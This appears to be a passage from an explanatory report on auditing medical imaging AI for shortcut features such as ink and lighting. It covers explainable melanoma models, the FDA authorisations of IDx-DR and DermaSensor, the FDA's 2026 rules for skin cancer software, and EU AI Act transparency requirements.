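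An auditor can also repeat the audit with each expert's labels. Suppose one expert's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and another's are both 70%. The 40-point gap would appear as 32 points with the first expert's labels and 16 with the second's. The size of the gap is uncertain, but the sign is more common in melanomas in both audits. If the direction differed between experts, the auditor would have no firm basis for a conclusion about the model.

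None of these studies repeated an audit in this way. The closest evidence comes from Silva-Clavería and colleagues, who trained the same network twice, once on one dermatologist's labels and once on labels inferred from all four. The two versions predicted the same set of signs in only 55.5% of the test images, and differed on at least two signs in almost 13%. Some of this difference could be due to chance in training. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train two versions on identical labels and compare them.

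### A melanoma assistant that gives dermatologists' reasons

Some developers build models that report diagnostic criteria along with the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated with criteria such as grey patterns or white lines. The model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria. It also outlines where it detected each criterion, using a saliency map trained to match the dermatologists' markings. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

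The researchers then asked 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, to diagnose the same images three times, at least two weeks apart. Their balanced accuracy averaged 66.2% without help, 72.3% when they next saw the model's diagnosis, and 73.2% when they finally saw its reasons as well. The last increase was not statistically significant.

The reasons had a clearer effect on attitudes. Seeing them alongside the model's diagnosis, rather than the diagnosis alone, raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. The clinicians also accepted more of the model's wrong diagnoses (67.9%, up from 63.0%), though this difference could be due to chance. Greater trust is useful only if it helps clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones, which this experiment does not show.

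Chanda and colleagues compared the model's reasons with the clinicians' by doubling the number of criteria that two lists shared and dividing by the total number of entries in both lists. If a clinician names grey patterns and white lines, and the model names grey patterns and black dots, the overlap is 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5. The average overlap was 0.27 between the model and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians. The model matched clinicians about as well as they matched one another, but both figures are low, so what the researchers call strong alignment is strong only relative to the agreement between clinicians.

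The overlap between the model's reasons and the clinician's was 0.46 when both diagnosed melanoma, but 0.23 when both diagnosed a mole. The model's most common reason for diagnosing a mole was "melanoma simulator", a harmless lesion that resembles melanoma. The researchers traced this to one dermatologist among the annotators, who had chosen that reason for most of the moles. Many clinicians in the study disagreed with that reason. The annotators also knew each diagnosis when they chose the criteria, which could have made the criteria seem more closely tied to melanoma than they are.

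In a second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they used a revised model. The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the model's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its reasons. This time the difference was statistically significant. However, everyone saw the images with reasons second, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same images again. The dermatologists' eyes also paused on more points when they disagreed with the model, whether or not they saw its reasons. This suggests that they examined those cases more closely, but it does not show whether the reasons changed their minds.

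In the 2024 model, the criteria determine the diagnosis. The 2025 model has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria, which let the researchers also train it on images without annotated criteria. This difference matters for an audit because the 2025 model's diagnosis does not have to follow from the criteria it displays. The model could identify a melanoma from ink and also correctly report white lines that had no influence on the diagnosis.

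Like any concept bottleneck model, even the 2024 model could use a shortcut to predict a criterion correctly. The researchers argue that shortcuts had little effect because the saliency maps concentrated on the lesion far more than an ordinary network's did. But they had trained the model to make its maps match the dermatologists' markings, so that concentration is partly a result of the training. They also scrambled the highlighted pixels and measured how much the model's output changed. This test is better evidence that the model used those regions, but it does not show which property of a region mattered.

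A model can also agree closely with a clinician while relying on a different feature. Suppose a clinician sees a blue-white veil in 50 of 100 images, and ink appears in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the others. A model that reports a veil exactly when it detects ink will agree with the clinician on 90 images, for a kappa of 0.8. That is higher than the median kappa between two EASY experts for any of the six groups of features. Conversely, a model that uses the veil correctly may often disagree with a clinician who overlooks faint veils. An auditor could tell these models apart by removing the ink from the images.

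## What medical device regulators require

In the United States, the maker of a medical imaging model has to show that the model performs well, but generally does not have to show which image features it relies on. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, asks for a description of the algorithm and evidence from clinical studies. European law also requires makers to help users interpret a model's output, but it does not require a concept audit either.

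### IDx-DR and its lesion detectors

IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for more than mild diabetic retinopathy (roughly grade 2 or above) or swelling of the central retina. A primary care clinic uses the result to decide whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018.

According to the University of Iowa (2018), IDx-DR has detectors for the lesions characteristic of diabetic retinopathy. This makes it similar to a concept bottleneck model, which can be easier to audit than an unrestricted network but can still use shortcuts. The university's description comes from an article about a study that the system's maker, IDx, funded.

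In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA notes that the system can analyse the "specific disease features that are important to a retina specialist". This brief remark about the design is the closest the decision comes to a concept audit. The summary contains no accuracy figures for individual lesion detectors and no test of how much the final result depends on each one.

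With the decision, the FDA also set special controls, which are requirements for this device and later ones of the same type. The maker must provide a "full characterization of technical parameters", including the algorithm, and describe how the camera hardware is likely to affect performance. None of the controls mentions lesions, so a maker could meet them with an unrestricted network that performed well enough.

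The main evidence was a trial of 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed a retina took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these by majority vote without seeing the system's results.

Of the 819 patients with usable results from both IDx-DR and the expert grading, 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly classified 556 of the other 621 as not having it, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the targets set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.9%, below the target. Sensitivity would have been 80.7% in a worst case where all patients without a completed expert grading were counted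 as diseased.

A trial like this protects against some shortcuts without identifying any. IDx-DR analysed photographs from only one camera model, the Topcon NW400, and the FDA authorised the system only for use with that model. The system therefore could not use differences between camera models to tell diseased eyes from healthy ones, whereas the pneumonia models tested by Zech and colleagues were helped by differences between hospitals. In a smaller study, three operators using two cameras of this model photographed 24 patients ten times each, and 99.6% of the results agreed.

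Accuracy did not differ significantly between the ten sites either. That is mildly reassuring, but the sites averaged only about 20 diseased patients each, so the trial could have missed a sizeable difference. Race also had no significant effect, but only about 14 participants (1.6%) were Asian, so the trial could have missed a difference there too.

### DermaSensor and a pattern without named signs

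DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, uses reflected light rather than pictures. A doctor holds its tip against a suspicious spot, and the device shines white light into the skin and measures how much returns at different wavelengths. An algorithm turns this spectrum into one of two results, "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and gives each "Investigate Further" result a score from 1 to 10. The device is meant to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over.

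DermaSensor's spectrum doesn't show a pigment network or blue-white veil, so an auditor can't test for those concepts. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, describes the method only as a "proprietary classifier algorithm" that analyses a pattern of light. An auditor could still test for other concepts, such as skin tone, by checking whether darker skin changes the score for the same kind of lesion.

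The main trial covered 1,579 lesions in 1,005 people, all of them biopsied.

| | DermaSensor | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (224 cancers and highly atypical moles) | 95.5% | 83.0% |
| Specificity (1,355 other lesions) | 20.7% | 54.2% |
| AUROC | 0.790 | 0.740 |

DermaSensor flagged 1,074 of the 1,355 lower-risk lesions. One of the trial's main targets was for sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100%. This is a low target, because a device that flagged 95% of lesions at random would have a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 5%. DermaSensor's total was 116%. The FDA accepted the low specificity because missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than an unnecessary referral, and because a doctor makes the final decision. In a separate study, 108 doctors judged pictures of lesions with and without the device's result. Seeing the result raised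 their sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4% and lowered their specificity from 44.2% to 32.4%.

The FDA also accepted the device's low repeatability in light of the clinical results, and had the repeatability figures included in the labelling. When doctors scanned a lesion twice and one scan was negative, the other was also negative only 46% of the time. An audit might have helped explain this, for example by testing whether pressure or the exact position of the tip changes the spectrum.

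The trial provided little evidence on darker skin, with only 12 melanomas or highly atypical moles in people with Fitzpatrick skin types IV to VI. The device flagged 10 of them and the doctors flagged 8. The FDA took this to suggest a margin of safety, but the 95% confidence interval for the device's detection rate runs from about 55% to 95%. The labelling includes a note on the shortage of data and advice to doctors to base referrals of pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on their own clinical concern.

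The FDA evidently does not require a device to rely on recognised diagnostic criteria. IDx-DR has detectors for signs that an ophthalmologist would recognise and DermaSensor relies on a pattern that no dermatologist uses, but the FDA authorised both largely because of their trial results.

### The 2026 rules for skin cancer software

The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) contains the FDA's most detailed recent requirements in this area. The order took effect in April 2026 and covers software that helps dermatologists and similarly trained doctors assess suspicious lesions. It moved two older devices, MelaFind and Nevisense, out of the strictest of the FDA's three device classes. Makers of similar devices can now seek clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market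 and meets the FDA's special controls.

Those controls concern performance in several ways:

- Doctors must diagnose the lesions more accurately with the device than without it.
- The device alone must catch at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, such as melanomas, unless the maker can justify a lower figure.
- Doctors like those who will use the device must select the test lesions, and the maker must justify the number and range of harmless look-alikes.
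- The maker must analyse results by relevant risk factors, including age, body site and skin type.
- The maker must test the software with specific camera or sensor hardware, and test whether results are repeatable across operators and "challenging use conditions".

The last requirement comes closest to a feature audit. A maker could partly meet it by testing its device under different lighting and camera settings. Such tests would probably have revealed the sensitivity to pink tints that DeGrave and colleagues found in two melanoma classifiers. But the FDA does not list conditions to test, and the order does not mention ink, rulers or hair.

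A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still meet the 90% rule. Suppose it catches 98% of melanomas with ink beside them and 70% of those without. If 80% of the melanomas in the trial have ink, its overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70% = 92.4%, and it passes. At a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them, its sensitivity would be 70%. The order requires testing under the expected conditions of use, which would prevent this discrepancy if the trial clinics marked lesions as often as later users do.

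The order also records a dispute about transparency. In 2022, the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers about the proposed change. Most thought more information was needed about how such devices perform in practice, and several recommended further controls, including "transparency regarding algorithm development". The FDA responded by requiring the labelling to describe the patients whose data the maker used to develop or train the algorithm, and to name groups for whom the device may not work as expected. These facts can help a dermatologist judge whether the device suits a patient, but they do not show what the algorithm learned from the data.

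The order does not cover consumer phone apps. When it appeared in March 2026, the FDA had not authorised any such app to assess skin lesions. Two of the five classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited came from consumer apps, so independent audits may be the only detailed scrutiny that some of these apps receive.

### US guidance and planned updates

The FDA has been slow to finish its broader guidance for AI devices. In January 2025, it published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, marked "Not for Implementation." It put the final version on its list of second-tier priorities for fiscal 2026. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even the final version will contain recommendations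 rather than binding rules.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the FDA's draft guidance addresses transparency and explainability for users. Under the draft, makers who build on a pre-trained model should also explain where the model came from and what data it was trained on, but it is unclear what they should do if they cannot find out. *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, lists what the labelling should contain. Two items, "all known limitations" and "metrics or visualization to provide context to the model output", could be relevant to an audit.

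A saliency map might count as such a visualization, though these maps are weak evidence of which image features a model uses. The item on limitations is more promising. A maker who finds that ink raises a classifier's melanoma score should mention this known limitation in the labelling. But a maker who never tests for ink has no such limitation to disclose, so the recommendation could discourage testing.

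The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued joint, non-binding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices in 2024. They advise makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, as well as its logic (how it reaches a result) when available. The phrase "when available" allows for models whose logic nobody can explain.

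Rules for updates also affect audits, because retraining can introduce a new shortcut without lowering overall accuracy. In a predetermined change control plan, a maker describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application for each. The FDA dates its guidance on such plans for AI devices to December 2024, while *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a version issued in August 2025. For skin cancer software, the FDA expects that new training data or a new cut-off would usually require a new application unless an approved plan covers the change. A maker could include a repeat feature audit after each retraining in its plan, but this would be optional.

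Regulators are still working out how to treat generative models, such as multimodal language models whose answers change with the prompt. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess these models' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and British officials discussed rules better suited to generative models at a conference that October.

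### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, like the US rules, focuses on safety and performance. Makers must provide a clinical evaluation and show that their software performs reliably and repeatably for its intended purpose. For software that runs on phones and tablets, they must also allow for outside conditions such as varying light. Lighting can change the scores from a melanoma app's classifier, but the maker can comply by testing accuracy under different lights, without finding out why the scores change.

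The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by an independent body. Article 13 requires such systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the system's output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. Article 10 requires makers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety.

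These provisions come closer to requiring an explanation than anything in the FDA's orders, but they do not define a sufficient explanation. A maker might argue that an accurate confidence score and clear instructions are enough for a doctor to interpret a result. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but only for a separate list of high-risk uses that does not cover medical devices in general.

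As adopted, the EU AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk AI systems to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028. Either way, the requirements do not yet bind device makers as of December 2026.

Boland and colleagues cite the AI Act and FDA guidelines as reasons to develop better ways of finding and preventing shortcuts. The rules give makers a reason to look for shortcuts, since these can make a model unsafe or biased. But a maker could examine its training data for bias, as Article 10 of the AI Act requires, without ever testing which features the trained model uses.

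The UK's device regulations derive from older EU law and likewise require devices to be safe and perform as intended. Since June 2025, makers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use. Neither set of rules requires a concept audit.

### Whether regulators should require explanations

In a well-known paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue against requiring explanations. They argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a model's decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation on internal and external data is a more direct way to establish safety. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs that work in trials, although nobody fully understands how.

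Some evidence weighs against requiring explanations. In the first study by Chanda and colleagues, showing clinicians a melanoma model's reasons increased their trust in it but did not significantly improve their diagnoses. Audits can also be wrong. In tests with planted artifacts, some audit methods gave high scores to features that were absent from the model's training data. If regulators required an audit without specifying a reliable method, makers could choose one that made their model look good.

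The argument for audits is based on failures that ordinary testing missed. Ink on the skin caused false alarms in a melanoma classifier that already had European approval, and a pneumothorax model performed worse in patients without a chest drain, which its overall AUROC did not show. Splitting the results by age, sex or skin type might not have revealed either problem.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to relying on an explanation when treating a particular patient, whereas an audit examines a model's behaviour across many images, ideally before any patient depends on it. Oakden-Rayner also led the pneumothorax study, which measured the gap by comparing performance with and without drains rather than using an explanation method. The ink experiment also tested performance.

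A regulator could require makers to test performance when a suspected shortcut is present, absent or altered, without requiring them to explain the model. The results would be sensitivities and specificities, which regulators already know how to judge. Methods such as counterfactual images and TCAV would help makers decide which features to test, and a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary experiment, not the loss of an authorisation. However, no list of features can be complete, and makers have little incentive to search hard for weaknesses in their own models.

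### Where an audit could fit

The FDA's 2026 order on skin cancer software already has places where makers could include audit results. The right-hand column of the table lists possible additions, none of which the order requires.

| Stage | What the order requires | What an audit could add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing test data | Lesions selected by typical users, with a justified range of harmless look-alikes | The same lesions with and without ink, or under different lighting |
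| Subgroup analysis | Results by relevant risk factors, including age, body site and skin type | Results by suspected shortcut, such as hair or a ruler |
| Labelling | Training population, performance by subgroup and known limitations | Image features that change the result, and by how much |
| Monitoring after sale | A study of performance in use, unless the FDA decides that none is needed | Checks for changes in the images, and a new audit after each update |

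Paired images would be especially useful because melanomas are scarce in trials. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a maker needs roughly 140 melanomas in each subgroup. The DermaSensor trial had only 48 melanomas and highly atypical moles combined, so splitting them by skin type and then by the presence of ink would leave too few in each group to compare. If researchers photograph each lesion with and without ink, every lesion serves as its own control. The gentian violet experiment detected a large effect this way with only 130 lesions.

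A specific warning in the labelling would be more useful than a general statement that image quality affects performance. For example, a doctor can easily follow the instruction "Remove ink before taking the photograph." A warning that a classifier's score changes with skin tone is harder to act on, because the doctor cannot know how much to adjust the result for a particular patient. In that case, the maker may need to retrain the model or restrict its use.

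Studies done after a device goes on sale can find shortcuts that nobody suspected, but they take time. The FDA generally expects makers of skin cancer software to enrol the last patient in such a study within three years of agreeing the protocol. A clinic could notice some problems sooner by monitoring its images. If an automatic scorer such as MONET showed that ink had become much more common, or that a new camera made every lesion pinker, the clinic could test the classifier on those images without waiting for missed melanomas to be discovered.
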